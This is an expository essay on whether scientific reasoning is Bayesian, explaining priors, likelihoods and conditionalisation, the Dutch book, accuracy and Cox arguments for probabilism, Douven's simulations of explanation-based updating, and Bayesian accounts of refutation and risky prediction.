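# Is scientific reasoning Bayesian? The case for the claim, and the charge that it only formalises prior judgement

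## Bayes' theorem and the claim that science is a case of it

Bayes' theorem is a formula for the probability of a hypothesis given some evidence, based on how probable the hypothesis was beforehand and how strongly it led one to expect that evidence. Thomas Bayes, an English clergyman, worked out the idea in an essay published posthumously in 1763. The formula is uncontroversial because it follows directly from the definition of conditional probability. Philosophers and statisticians argue about the much larger thesis that scientific reasoning from evidence to theory is, in general, an application of the formula. On this view, a doctor reading a blood test and a biologist weighing the fossil record are reasoning in the same way. People who hold the thesis call themselves Bayesians. In *Challenges to Bayesian Confirmation Theory*, Norton (2009) grants that theirs has become the leading account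 of evidence among philosophers of science, then catalogues the reasons for doubting it. Doubters often complain that applying the formula only restates prior judgements in numerical form.

### Degrees of belief, and how evidence changes them

Bayesians start from the fact that people believe some things more strongly than others. A geologist may be nearly certain that a rock is volcanic and only mildly confident about its age. Bayesians call the strength of a belief a degree of belief and represent it by a number between 0 and 1. In the 1920s Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher and mathematician, proposed measuring it by betting. Someone whose degree of belief in a proposition is 0.3 will pay up to $3 for a ticket that returns $10 if the proposition is true. The numbers must also satisfy the axioms of probability. None may be negative, the probabilities of all the alternatives must sum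 to 1, and the probability that either of two incompatible propositions is true must equal the sum of their separate probabilities. Degrees of belief that meet these conditions are called coherent. If a person gives 0.8 to rain tomorrow and 0.8 to no rain, their degrees of belief are incoherent because they sum to 1.6.

Three terms recur throughout the subject. The prior is the probability of a hypothesis before a particular piece of evidence comes in, and the posterior is its probability afterwards. The likelihood is the probability of the evidence on the assumption that the hypothesis is true. (In everyday English "likelihood" and "probability" are synonyms; here a likelihood is never the probability of the hypothesis.) If H stands for the hypothesis, E for the evidence, and the vertical bar for "given", the theorem reads:

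P(H|E) = P(E|H) × P(H) / P(E)

The denominator, P(E), is the probability of getting the evidence one way or another, whether H is true or false.

Suppose an astronomer gives a probability of 0.2 to the hypothesis that a star has a planet, and a telescope then records a dip in the star's light. If there is a planet, the probability of a dip is 0.8. If there is none, dark spots on the star or a fault in the instrument might still produce a dip, with a probability of 0.1. The probability of a planet and a dip together is 0.2 × 0.8, or 0.16, and the probability of a dip without a planet is 0.8 × 0.1, or 0.08. The total probability of a dip was therefore 0.24, and the posterior for the planet is 0.16 divided by 0.24, or two thirds.

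The same sum is easier in odds, the ratio of the probability that something is true to the probability that it is false:

P(H|E) / P(not-H|E) = [P(E|H) / P(E|not-H)] × [P(H) / P(not-H)]

The factor in the first square bracket is the likelihood ratio, here 0.8 divided by 0.1, or 8. A prior of 0.2 amounts to odds of 1:4, and multiplying by 8 gives 8:4, or 2:1, which is the probability of two thirds found in the previous paragraph. This form separates the contribution of the evidence from the prior opinion. A more sceptical colleague with a prior of 0.02 (odds of 1:49) applies the same factor of 8 and arrives at 8:49, a probability of about 0.14. The colleague therefore still thinks the planet improbable, although both astronomers gave the dip the same weight.

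Bayes' theorem relates probabilities that a person holds at a single time, so it does not by itself require anyone to change their mind. Learning needs a further rule, conditionalisation, which says that on learning E, one's new probability for H should be one's old probability for H given E. Strevens (2005), in *Bayes, Bayes' Theorem, Bayesian Approach to Philosophy of Science*, insists that the theorem and the rule are quite different propositions. Mathematics alone cannot establish the rule, because the old and new probabilities belong to separate distributions, and the axioms constrain each distribution only separately.

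The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* divides conditionalisation into two steps, which set the probability of every possibility that conflicts with the evidence to zero and then scale up the remaining probabilities until they sum to 1. The astronomer began with four possibilities: planet and dip (0.16), planet and no dip (0.04), dip without planet (0.08), and neither (0.72). Observing the dip eliminates the two possibilities without one. The other two had probabilities of 0.16 and 0.08, and their ratio is still 2 to 1 after the observation. Keeping this ratio fixed is central to the rule, and it is appealing because a dip that both possibilities include gives no reason to raise the probability of one relative to the other.

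Some applications of Bayes' theorem raise no philosophical difficulty. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Bayes' Theorem*, a widely read online tutorial, opens with a breast cancer screening problem in which every number could come from counting patients. One per cent of the women screened have cancer; 80 per cent of those with cancer test positive, as do 9.6 per cent of those without it. A woman who tests positive therefore has a 7.8 per cent chance of having cancer.

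Bayes' theorem is harder to apply when there are no frequencies to count. The philosopher Henry Kyburg, in *Scope of Bayesian Reasoning* (posted in 2015), finds this difficulty even in the textbook case of drawing from urns. A strict frequentist, for whom probability belongs only to classes of repeatable trials, will assign a probability to the general event of choosing the first urn, but not to someone's having chosen it at eleven o'clock on one particular Friday. Kyburg, like Bayesians, thinks this restriction is a mistake. General relativity is a harder case, because no one has a collection of universes in which to count how often it holds. A prior for such a theory has to be something other than a frequency, and Bayesians have disagreed for a century about what.

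### How the claim grew

The Marquis de Laplace, the French mathematician and astronomer, gave the theorem its general form and was its first prominent advocate. In *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (English translation 1902), he calls it the fundamental principle for "passing from events to causes". From it he derived a rule for repeated events: after n occurrences without a failure, the probability of another is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Taking recorded history as five thousand years of sunrises, he put the odds on the sun's rising tomorrow at 1,826,214 to 1, but added that they are incomparably greater for anyone who understands what regulates the days and seasons. He concluded that probability theory is "only common sense reduced to calculus". Shortly before that, however, he conceded that one can almost never calculate the probability of results reached by induction, analogy and the testing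 of hypotheses, the methods by which he said science advances.

The larger thesis then received little attention. According to Norton, nineteenth-century writers on induction mostly followed Francis Bacon and John Stuart Mill, who offered methods for isolating causes and made little use of probability. The revival began with Ramsey in 1926 and the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti in 1937. Both treated probability as personal degree of belief and argued that beliefs should be coherent because an incoherent person will accept bets that lose money whatever happens. Their approach grew into subjective Bayesianism, which permits any coherent prior. The American statistician Leonard Savage took it up in 1954, and Wesley Salmon recalls in *The Appraisal of Theories* (1991) that personalists like Savage adopted the name "Bayesian". In 1970, Salmon had proposed Bayes' theorem as the basic schema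 for scientific confirmation, without tying it to any one interpretation of probability.

Others wanted priors that did not vary from person to person. Harold Jeffreys, a Cambridge geophysicist, laid down rules for choosing them in *Theory of Probability* (1939) and applied the results to problems of measurement. In 1950 Rudolf Carnap, a philosopher of the Vienna Circle, treated probability as a logical relation between evidence and hypothesis, similar to entailment but weaker. The physicist Edwin Jaynes went furthest, in *Probability Theory: The Logic of Science*, published posthumously in 2003. Objective Bayesianism is the view that rules beyond coherence narrow the choice of prior, perhaps to a single one. Its best-known rule, the principle of indifference, is to spread probability evenly over the possibilities unless there is a reason not to.

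Colin Howson and Peter Urbach developed the subjective version into a full philosophy of science in *Scientific Reasoning: The Bayesian Approach* (1989). *Bayesian reasoning in science* (Urbach and Howson, 1991), published in *Nature*, argued that, unlike its main rivals, the approach had a sound foundation in logic and handled both deterministic and statistical theories. Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and artificial intelligence, presented the thesis to a popular audience in its strongest form. His tutorial describes a revolution that "claims to subsume even the experimental method itself as a special case", and it counts Karl Popper's falsificationism as another special case.

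Not all philosophers accept the Bayesian account. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Confirmation* (2013) still sets out three families of theory, of which the Bayesian is one. In another, instances support a generalisation, as white swans support "all swans are white". In the third, a theory gains support when its deduced consequences turn out true. Norton thinks it prudent to expect the Bayesian tradition to recede, since such traditions have risen and fallen before.

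### Three claims under one slogan

"Science is Bayesian" can mean several things, and a good deal of the quarrel comes from sliding between them.

On the most philosophical reading, the claim is that an ideally rational reasoner would hold coherent degrees of belief and revise them by conditionalisation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists some of what this requires: degrees of belief precise to any number of decimal places, a perfect fit among all of them, and certainty about every logical truth, including theorems that no one has yet proved. No human meets this standard. Defenders reply that an ideal can guide people who fall short of it, so human failings do not refute the claim.

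A second reading is that good scientists already reason in roughly this way, even if they wouldn't describe it in these terms. Evidence of human error matters a great deal to this reading, and some of it comes from Bayesian enthusiasts. Yudkowsky reports that only about 15 per cent of doctors get the screening problem right, and that most put the woman's chance of cancer at 70 to 80 per cent. He also describes an experiment, published by Lawrence Phillips and Ward Edwards in 1966, in which people judged whether chips came from a mostly red bag or a mostly blue one. If one bag is 70 per cent red and 30 per cent blue, and the other is the reverse, drawing eight red chips and four blue ones makes the red bag 97 per cent probable. Most people said 70 to 80 per cent. The doctors made far too much of the evidence and the chip-drawers too little, which is hard to reconcile with any single approximation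 to Bayes' theorem. However, puzzles with stated numbers are quite different from a physicist's judgement in a familiar field, so the second reading could still be true.

The third, practical claim is that scientists should write down priors, calculate posteriors and publish them. One can hold this claim without the other two, or the other two without it. Laplace thought all knowledge rested on probability but doubted that anyone could do the calculations for most of it. Andrew Gelman, a Columbia University statistician who uses Bayesian methods in his work, has nearly the opposite combination of views. In a comment printed with John Horgan's *Bayes's Theorem* in Scientific American, Gelman calls Bayesian methods a great way to draw inferences within a statistical model, but says the phrase "the probability that a model or a hypothesis is true" is meaningless outside a few narrow cases.

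Strevens observes that Bayesians alternate between describing how scientists weigh evidence and prescribing how they should. In *The Duhem Problem* (2018), for example, a critic summarises Howson and Urbach as holding that scientists' degrees of belief obey the probability calculus or, if they do not, that they should. Either claim is acceptable on its own, but someone who falls back on the second whenever the first runs into difficulty cannot go on citing the practice of great scientists as support.

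### What the critics object to

The complaint that Bayes' theorem merely formalises prior judgement also comes in several versions, and they call for different answers.

One version of the charge is that a Bayesian can reconstruct any inference by choosing suitable probabilities. Norton takes an example from Carnap. Three ravens, each either black or not, make eight possible combinations. Suppose each combination is equally probable and two of the ravens are observed to be black. Two equally probable combinations remain, so the probability that the third raven is black is one half, the same as before the observations. Carnap disliked that result and reweighted the combinations so that ravens tended to match. If, for instance, each possible total of black ravens (none, one, two or three) gets a probability of one quarter, shared equally among the combinations that produce it, then after two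 black ravens the third is black with probability three quarters, which agrees with Laplace's rule. Both assignments are coherent. Norton argues that the lesson to expect more of the same came from the weights, not the probability calculus, and he remarks that "sometimes it seems that almost any norm could be justified" in this way. Strevens reports that Howson accepted this but drew a milder conclusion, that the Bayesian apparatus is a framework for carrying out whatever theory of confirmation one likes. Clark Glymour, a philosopher of science, has made a related charge against Bayesian accounts of historical episodes.

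A more familiar version is that the prior decides the answer. Horgan, a science journalist, allows that the screening problem has a respectable prior, but complains that elsewhere the prior is often guesswork. He says people can guess about strings or multiverses, cite weak evidence, and end up with a belief that looks calculated, which he sums up as "Garbage in, garbage out." Gelman replied that all the parts of a statistical model are guesswork, and that it is odd to distrust the prior while taking for granted the assumptions that generate the likelihoods.

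When a hypothesis has more than one rival, the priors also affect the likelihood ratio, so the dependence on priors runs deeper than the example of the two astronomers suggests. Suppose the evidence has a probability of 0.5 under hypothesis H, 0.9 under rival A and 0.1 under rival B. Two scientists both give H a prior of 0.2. The first gives A 0.7 and B 0.1, and for her the evidence lowers the probability of H to about 0.14. The second gives A 0.1 and B 0.7, and for him the evidence raises it to about 0.38. They agree on every likelihood and on the prior for H, yet disagree about whether the evidence counts for or against H. Some Bayesians find this reasonable, since one scientist expected the evidence much more than the other did. Critics find it intolerable because they think agreement about what evidence supports is what makes science possible.

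The remaining version would stand even if everyone shared the same priors. The theorem distributes probability over a list of hypotheses, and someone has to write the list. Scientists invent theories, notice that an instrument is faulty, and realise that an auxiliary hypothesis (an extra assumption needed to derive a prediction from a theory) was false. A critic can hold that this is most of the hard work, and that the theorem applies only once it is done. Strevens points out that the calculation needs a list that covers every possibility, and nobody has thought of every possible theory. Bayesians can add a catch-all hypothesis, that none of the theories on the list is true, but it makes no definite prediction, so someone must set its likelihood by judgement. The astronomer's figure of 0.1 for a dip without a planet already involves this problem, since it has to cover causes that no one has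 yet imagined. Yudkowsky concedes the limit too, writing that no theory can be finally confirmed because "we can't range over all possible alternative explanations".

Data-driven methods in computing pose a separate challenge. They fit predictions to data and are judged by their accuracy on new data, without stating probabilities for hypotheses. A program that learns to forecast the weather from decades of records need not assign a prior to any theory of the atmosphere. If such methods predict as well as explicitly Bayesian ones, or better, the Bayesian framework may be unnecessary. Frequentist statistics contains an older version of this idea. Its defenders judge a procedure by how rarely it leads to error and care less about whether anyone's opinions are coherent. A Bayesian can reply that every learning method has an inductive bias, which favours one generalisation over another that fits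 the same data, and that this bias functions as a prior. A Bayesian can also reply that forecasting well and judging whether a theory is true are different tasks.

### The kinds of evidence

No single kind of evidence bears on all of this. Theorems can show what stated assumptions imply for an ideal reasoner, but not whether working scientists meet those assumptions. Historical cases can show whether Bayesian reconstructions match the judgements scientists made, although historians usually choose the probabilities already knowing who turned out to be right. Statistical practice shows where explicit calculation helps and where even committed Bayesians use other methods, and published analyses sometimes report how much a different prior would change the result. Surveys that ask researchers for their priors and then record how they revise them are the most direct test of the claim that good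 scientists reason this way, but they depend on people being able to express their beliefs accurately as numbers. Machine-learning experiments allow the cleanest comparison, because the experimenter can hold the data fixed and change only the method. However, they usually measure predictive accuracy on a well-defined task, which is a different problem from deciding whether to believe a theory such as general relativity.

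## Mathematical arguments that rational belief must obey probability

Ramsey and de Finetti defended coherence with an argument about betting. Later philosophers added an argument from accuracy, and the American physicist Richard Cox offered one that uses neither betting nor accuracy. Each argument combines a theorem with premises about what a rational person is like. Hardly anyone disputes the theorems about betting and accuracy, so debate over those two arguments concerns their premises, but Cox's mathematics had a gap.

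### The betting argument

Suppose someone has a degree of belief of 0.6 in a proposition A and 0.6 in its negation. By Ramsey's measure, she thinks 60 cents is a fair price for a ticket that returns $1 if A is true, and for one that returns $1 if A is false. She buys both from a bookmaker for $1.20. Exactly one will pay, so she loses 20 cents whether or not A is true. If both beliefs had been 0.4, the bookmaker would have bought the tickets from her for 80 cents and collected $1. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book.

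In a second example, P and Q are propositions that cannot both be true. Suppose she prices a $1 ticket on P at 20 cents, one on Q at 30 cents, and one on "P or Q" at 60 cents. She will then sell the two separate tickets for a total of 50 cents and buy the combined one for 60. She owes on one of the separate tickets whatever she collects on the combined one, so she loses 10 cents whether or not either proposition is true.

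The argument in Hájek's *Dutch Book Arguments* starts from the premise that a person's degrees of belief match her betting prices. By a mathematical theorem, if those prices break the axioms of probability, some set of bets at those prices guarantees a loss. The argument also assumes that being open to such a loss is irrational. Hájek adds a premise that many presentations omit, that coherent prices, which obey the axioms, are safe from a guaranteed loss. Without it, everybody might be exposed, and exposure would be no reason to prefer coherent beliefs. John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman independently proved this converse theorem in 1955. By a coherent person's own reckoning, every bet at her own price has an expected gain of zero, and so does any finite collection of them, so no such collection can lose in every case.

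Critics focus on the link between believing and betting. Clark Glymour, in *Why I Am Not a Bayesian*, points out that a bettor may doubt that the bookmaker will pay, or may enjoy or dislike risk for its own sake. For many propositions, nobody will ever offer her an acceptable bet. She can also protect herself without changing her beliefs, by turning down some bets even when she thinks the odds favour her. Glymour grants that the argument provides "a kind of justification", since coherent beliefs avoid one sort of absurdity, but there are other ways to avoid it.

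Bacchus, Kyburg and Thalos go further in *Against Conditionalization* (1988), arguing that a cool-headed investor's prices for A and not-A should add up to slightly less than 1, because betting on both sides ties up her money until the answer comes in and she wants a return on it. To block this, the Bayesian has to suppose that she must post odds and accept every bet at those odds. But then the odds need not reflect her beliefs. For example, a man who gives heads a probability of 0.4 can avoid a Dutch book by posting even money on both heads and tails. Bacchus and his co-authors call guarding against a cunning bookmaker who may never turn up "paranoia, not rationality".

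The usual reply is that the bookmaker only illustrates a flaw in the person's valuations, which exists even if nobody offers her a bet. Ramsey wrote that an incoherent person's choices would depend on "the precise form in which the options were offered him". In the example with three tickets, a ticket on P and a ticket on Q together pay exactly what a ticket on "P or Q" pays, yet she values the pair at 50 cents and the single ticket at 60. Brad Armendt calls valuing the same thing in two different ways "divided-mind inconsistency".

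This answers the objection that there is no bookmaker, but it assumes that a package of bets is worth the sum of its parts. Hájek describes a traveller who needs bus fare that neither of two prizes would cover alone, so the two bets together are worth far more to her than the sum of their separate values. The prizes could instead be in units of utility, which measure how much she values an outcome. But the standard definition of utility rests on a theorem that already derives probabilities from her preferences, which would make the betting argument redundant. The philosopher David Christensen has a different worry, that it seems odd to diagnose an intellectual mistake, such as being more confident of P than of "P or Q", as a fault in someone's preferences among tickets.

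### Accuracy

In 1998 the philosopher James Joyce published an argument that does not rely on preferences. He treats a degree of belief as an estimate of a truth value, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and measures inaccuracy by squared error. If A is true, beliefs of 0.6 in A and 0.6 in not-A are off by 0.4 and 0.6, for a total penalty of 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52. If A is false, the two errors swap and the total is the same. Beliefs of 0.5 and 0.5 have a penalty of 0.50 in both cases. The person with the incoherent beliefs could therefore have been closer to the truth, and could have worked this out without knowing whether A is true.

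The reason is geometrical. If the two beliefs are plotted as a point on a plane, the coherent pairs lie on the straight line between (1, 0) and (0, 1), which represent the two ways the world might be. If a point is off the line, moving it at right angles to the line until they meet brings it closer to both ends. Here the point moves from (0.6, 0.6) to (0.5, 0.5), and the square of the distance it moves is 0.02, the difference between the penalties.

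Joel Predd and colleagues proved a general version in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (2007). Every incoherent set of beliefs scores worse than some coherent set in every possible case, and this is not true of any coherent set. According to Pruss's *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules* (2021), the theorem assumes finitely many possibilities and a penalty that is additive over propositions, continuous and strictly proper. Later work removed the additivity assumption, and Pruss replaced continuity with the weakest condition that suffices.

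Properness is the condition that matters philosophically. A scoring rule is strictly proper if someone whose probability is p expects the smallest penalty only from announcing p. Squared error meets this condition, but the plain size of the error does not. Someone who is 70 per cent sure of A expects an error of 0.42 if she reports 0.7 and only 0.30 if she reports 1, so she would do better to exaggerate. The argument also fails under that measure, because no pair of beliefs in A and not-A beats any other both when A is true and when it is false. For example, (0.6, 0.6) and (0.5, 0.5) score exactly 1 in either case. It is reasonable to want a measure that rewards candour, but the definition of properness starts from a person who calculates expectations with coherent probabilities, so a critic may suspect that the choice of measure already assumes the conclusion. Norton devotes a chapter of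 *The Material Theory of Induction* to the charge of circularity.

The theorem also gives no reason to choose one coherent set of beliefs over another. Beliefs of 0.6 in A and 0.4 in not-A score 0.32 if A is true and 0.72 if it is false. No other pair of beliefs scores lower in both cases, and the same is true of 0.9 and 0.1.

### Cox's theorem and its gap

In 1946 Cox asked what any numerical measure of plausibility would have to be like. He assumed that plausibility is a single real number, that the plausibility of not-A depends only on that of A, and that the plausibility of "A and B" depends only on that of B and that of A given B. Let F be the function that combines these last two numbers. One can build up "A and B and C" by joining either pair first, and the result should be the same, so F must satisfy

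F(x, F(y, z)) = F(F(x, y), z)

This is the associative law, which ordinary multiplication obeys. If F is also continuous and strictly increasing, and the law holds for all values, then plausibilities can be rescaled so that F becomes multiplication, as in the product rule for probabilities. The assumption about negation then leads to the rule that the rescaled plausibilities of A and not-A sum to 1.

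The rescaling weakens the conclusion. Someone who writes down the square of every probability gives heads and tails 0.25 each for a fair coin. She satisfies Cox's conditions, since the square of a product is the product of the squares, and she can recover one half each by taking square roots. The theorem would establish only that her numbers can be converted into probabilities. Showing that she should bet 50 cents instead of 25 requires a further argument about what the numbers are for.

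Jaynes made the theorem central to his book. The computer scientist Joseph Halpern showed in *A Counterexample to Theorems of Cox and Fine* (2011) that it fails when the number of possibilities is finite. He constructed a measure of plausibility that meets Cox's assumptions, and even stronger ones, but cannot be rescaled into a probability. Cox's reasoning establishes the associative law only for triples of numbers that occur as plausibilities. A finite set of possibilities gives only finitely many such triples, so F may break the law for others.

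One repair is to assume that the plausibilities lie so densely along the scale that continuity fills the gaps. But Halpern notes in *Cox's Theorem Revisited* that this requires infinitely many possibilities, so the repaired theorem does not apply to a die or to a list of five rival theories. The other repair is to assume associativity directly. Halpern, who had earlier denied that Cox saw the need for this assumption, acknowledges in the same paper that Cox did see it at one point in 1946, but he considers the assumption a strong one. Accepting it already means accepting a good part of the conclusion.

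One can also reject the first assumption, that a degree of belief is a single real number. Bacchus and colleagues find no such number when they introspect about tomorrow's rain, and they think an interval is a more plausible measure of belief. The betting argument does not rule out intervals. Hájek cites Cedric Smith's 1961 result that a person who buys bets at one price and sells them only at a higher one can violate the axioms and still avoid every sure loss.

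### Why conditionalisation needs its own argument

The arguments so far concern beliefs held at a single time. Bacchus and colleagues use an example to show how little these arguments imply about learning. A woman gives S a probability of 0.30 and "S and T" a probability of 0.15, then learns that T is true. Coherence puts no limit on her new probability for S, which could be 0.75. If she had given T a probability of 0.30 beforehand, conditionalisation would give 0.15 / 0.30, or 0.5. Colin Howson, in *Dutch Book Arguments and Consistency*, credits the general point to Ian Hacking, who observed in 1967 that no betting strategy based on the new beliefs guarantees a loss as long as those beliefs are themselves coherent.

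David Lewis answered by spreading the bets over time. Suppose the woman plans in advance to move to 0.75 for S if she learns T. Today her probability for S given T is 0.5, so she thinks $50 is a fair price for a ticket that pays $100 if S is true, with the price refunded if T is false. The bookmaker buys this ticket from her. He also sells her, for $7.50, a ticket that pays $25 if T is true. If T is false, she refunds the $50 and has lost $7.50. If T is true, she gains $17.50 on the second ticket, but she now values a $100 ticket on S at $75, and the bookmaker sells her one. The payouts on the two S tickets cancel out, but she sold at $50 and bought at $75, so she loses $25 on them and $7.50 overall. Brian Skyrms proved the converse, that someone who plans to conditionalise is safe from such a guaranteed loss.

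Fewer philosophers accept this argument than the one for coherence. If Jack gives rain a probability of 0.3 and Jill gives it 0.4, a bookmaker can buy a $1 ticket from Jack for 30 cents, sell it to Jill for 40, and keep 10 cents. Nobody concludes that Jack and Jill are irrational, and Christensen asks why one person's opinions at two times should have to be more consistent with each other than Jack's and Jill's are. A Bayesian can answer that the woman's plan and her present prices belong to a single state of mind. That is a fair defence of planning to conditionalise, but it is a weaker argument against someone who made no plan, or who learns T and at the same moment thinks of an explanation she had never considered.

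Conditionalisation can also be defended on grounds of accuracy. By the woman's present beliefs, S is true in half the cases in which T is true. In those cases, she expects a belief of 0.5 in S to have a squared error of 0.25, and a belief of 0.75 to have one of about 0.31. Hilary Greaves and David Wallace proved in 2006 that anyone who has coherent beliefs and measures accuracy with a proper score expects conditionalisation to leave her at least as accurate as any other plan for updating.

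### Douven's simulations

The philosopher Igor Douven thinks these arguments cover the losses from following other rules but not the benefits. He observes that people also lose money by dining out, but they get something in return. In *The Ecological Rationality of Explanatory Reasoning*, Douven (2020) used computer simulations to find out what benefits a different rule might have.

He simulated coins with eleven possible biases, from 0 (never heads) to 1 (always heads) in steps of 0.1, and gave each bias the same prior. One simulated learner conditionalised after every toss. The other also multiplied each prior by its likelihood, but before rescaling it added a bonus of 0.05 to the bias that best explained the tosses so far, meaning the one closest to the observed frequency of heads. After a single head, the always-heads hypothesis has a probability of 0.18 under conditionalisation and 0.26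 under the bonus rule.

Douven ran 1,000 sequences of 500 tosses for each bias and recorded when the probability of the true bias first passed 0.9. With an always-heads coin, he reports that this took 23 tosses with conditionalisation and 14 with the bonus rule. With other coins, the bonus learner most often reached that threshold at around the hundredth toss, and the conditionaliser mostly well after that. Measured by squared error, the bonus rule was slightly less accurate for most biases, though no difference was statistically significant.

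He then simulated doctors in an intensive-care unit, where delay and the wrong treatment each raised a patient's chance of dying. The doctors received one test result per unit of time and treated the patient as soon as their probability for some diagnosis passed 0.9. Each run began with 200 doctors, of whom 50 conditionalised and the rest used one of three explanation-based rules, with bonuses drawn at random. Every doctor saw 100 patients, and the better-performing half survived and duplicated themselves. After 100 generations the conditionalisers had died out. The largest group of survivors used the original bonus rule, with an average bonus of about 0.01.

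A Bayesian has a good reply to the hospital case. The true diagnoses came up at random, just as the doctors' priors assumed, so conditionalisation gave the right probabilities on average. The disadvantage came from combining it with a fixed threshold. A doctor who adds a bonus reaches 0.9 sooner, and in effect acts on weaker evidence. A Bayesian doctor could do the same by lowering her threshold when delay is dangerous, as she would anyway if she weighed the expected benefits. Douven took the threshold from studies of how physicians decide, which makes it realistic but is no reason to count the result against conditionalisation. Speed alone is also a poor measure. A rule that waited for ten tosses and then became certain of the bias matching the count would be faster still whenever it was right, but with a fair coin it would be wrong three times in four.

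However, Douven notes that the accuracy theorem concerns expected accuracy, calculated from the beliefs the person is about to give up. If her prior is badly wrong, another rule may serve her better. Borut Trpin and Max Pellert, in *Inference to the best explanation in uncertain evidential situations*, simulated learners who were unsure how each coin had landed, and found that a version of the bonus rule was faster and generally more accurate than its Bayesian counterpart. Douven and Sylvia Wenmackers, in *Inference to the Best Explanation versus Bayes's Rule in a Social Setting* (2017), found an advantage for the bonus rule among agents who also averaged their neighbours' opinions. This comparison is less direct, since a thorough Bayesian would treat a neighbour's opinion as evidence and conditionalise on it.

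### Howson's comparison with deductive logic

Even if all the arguments succeed, they fix only how a person's beliefs must relate to one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a coherent person who has seen a hundred black ravens may become less confident that the next will be black. Suppose we reweight Carnap's three-raven example so that "all black" and "none black" have a probability of 0.05 each, and each of the six mixed combinations has 0.15. The third raven is then black with probability one half. After two black ravens, that falls to 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.15), or one quarter. No bookmaker can guarantee a profit from someone with these beliefs, and no other set of beliefs is closer to the truth in every case. The theorems also don't determine which hypotheses to consider.

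Howson accepts that Bayes' theorem does not supply priors, but denies that this is a defect. He regards the axioms of probability as conditions of consistency, and the Bayesian theory as a logic for beliefs that come in degrees. Deductive logic does not supply its premises either. From "all metals conduct electricity" and "sodium is a metal" it follows that sodium conducts electricity, but chemists have to find out whether all metals do. On this view priors are premises, and it is a mistake to expect a logic to provide them.

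The bare complaint that Bayes' theorem returns only what someone put into it is weak, since the same is true of every valid deduction. People still learn from deductions because they do not see in advance what their premises commit them to. The doctors who misjudged the cancer-screening problem had every figure they needed, and formalising their judgement would have corrected it.

The comparison is weaker when the critic complains that the premises are arbitrary. Glymour remarks that the missing premises of a scientist's deductive argument, once filled in, "are not arbitrary", and that people discussing the same subject often share them. A chemist who says that all metals conduct can point to experiments. A subjective Bayesian can point to the evidence that produced her current prior from an earlier one, but the only constraint on her earliest prior is coherence. Howson can fairly reply that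 deductive justifications also come to an end somewhere. Many Bayesians add that enough shared evidence will bring people with different priors into agreement, but until it does, the logic gives no grounds for rejecting any of those priors.

Howson's defence also weakens the original thesis. Physicists must not contradict themselves, but that does not make physics a special case of deductive logic. If probability constrains scientists only as logical consistency does, their reasoning should respect it, but most of what makes the reasoning good, such as expecting the next raven to be black, comes from the premises.

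Taken strictly, the comparison with deductive logic does not cover learning. Someone who sees that her beliefs entail something incredible may accept the conclusion or give up a premise, and deductive logic does not determine which. By Hacking's argument, consistency among degrees of belief is just as permissive over time, since the woman who moved from 0.30 to 0.75 on learning T was coherent before and after. Howson's defence therefore covers the axioms but not conditionalisation, and a claim about how scientists should respond to evidence needs both.

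## Rules of scientific method derived from Bayes' theorem

Glymour doubts that betting arguments have converted many people to Bayesianism. In *Why I Am Not a Bayesian*, he attributes much of its appeal to its ability to derive principles that people already consider common sense from weak assumptions about priors, or none at all. Scientists give up theories whose predictions fail, and they are more impressed when a risky prediction comes true than when a safe one does. They also want evidence of different kinds and distrust theories with many adjustable parts. If these rules follow from Bayes' theorem, even someone unpersuaded by betting arguments has a reason to take the Bayesian account seriously. The strength of that reason depends on how much of each rule comes from the theorem and how much from priors that someone chose.

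### Failed predictions and risky ones

Suppose a hypothesis H entails an observation E, so that if H is true, the probability that E fails to appear is 0. If E does fail to appear, the theorem multiplies the prior of H by 0, and the posterior is 0 whatever the prior was. If E appears, the posterior is P(H)/P(E). With a prior of 0.2 and a P(E) of 0.5, for example, the posterior is 0.4. Success therefore raises the probability of H, but makes H certain only if every rival hypothesis gave E a probability of 0. Popper built his philosophy of science on the same asymmetry, that a failed prediction can refute a theory but no number of successes can prove it.

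Real refutations seldom reduce a theory's probability to 0. No later evidence could raise it again, so a careful Bayesian allows for a faulty instrument or a mistaken auxiliary hypothesis. Arbital's *Bayesian view of scientific virtues*, an online tutorial, points out that in the nineteenth century Uranus was not where Newton's theory predicted. Astronomers kept the theory, and in 1846 they found Neptune, whose pull explained the discrepancy. Mercury also strayed from its predicted path, but in that case they eventually gave up Newton's theory. The Bayesian explanation is that Einstein's theory made Mercury's observed path much more probable than Newton's did, while nobody had a rival theory that did better on Uranus. In practice, a refutation is a very large likelihood ratio in favour of some alternative.

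A risky prediction gains a theory more support when it comes true because probabilities sum to 1, so a theory can make one outcome very probable only by making others improbable. Arbital compares two theories about a rock that someone is about to drop. The first says that rocks do what they want, which suits any outcome equally well, so falling, rising and doing something else each have a probability of 1/3. The second says that most things fall, so falling has a probability of 0.95 and each of the other outcomes 0.025. If the rock falls, the likelihood ratio is 0.95 to 1/3, or nearly 3 to 1 in favour of the second theory. If it rises, the ratio is about 13 to 1 against the second theory. Popper complained that Freud's psychology was compatible with anything a person might do. Such a theory neither loses nor gains much support whatever the person does.

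Precise predictions gain more support when they come true, for the same reason. In Arbital's next example, Galileo and Aristotle drop a ball from a 45-metre tower and time it with a watch that shows only whole seconds. Aristotle thinks that readings from 0 to 4 are equally probable, at 0.2 each. Galileo calculates that the fall will take just over three seconds, and gives a reading of 3 a probability of 0.9. The watch shows 3, which favours Galileo by 0.9 to 0.2, or 4.5 to 1. Aristotle objects that Galileo's theory, with its exact constant and its squared time, is one of a great many equally complicated theories and should therefore start with a lower prior. He sets the penalty at 20 bits, which is his own judgement and doesn't follow from either man's predictions. Each bit halves the odds, so Galileo starts about a million to one behind. Nine readings of 3 would multiply his odds by about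 757,000, which is not quite enough. A tenth would raise that to 3.4 million and put him ahead by roughly 3 to 1.

### Varied evidence

Galileo's ten results have to come from drops at different heights. If he only repeated the first drop, Aristotle would soon expect a reading of 3 as confidently as Galileo did, and each further repetition would have a likelihood ratio close to 1. A drop from a new height, where Aristotle again has no idea what the reading will be, multiplies the odds in Galileo's favour by another 4.5. Evidence of a new kind counts for more than repetition because the rival theory's predictions have not yet been adjusted to fit it.

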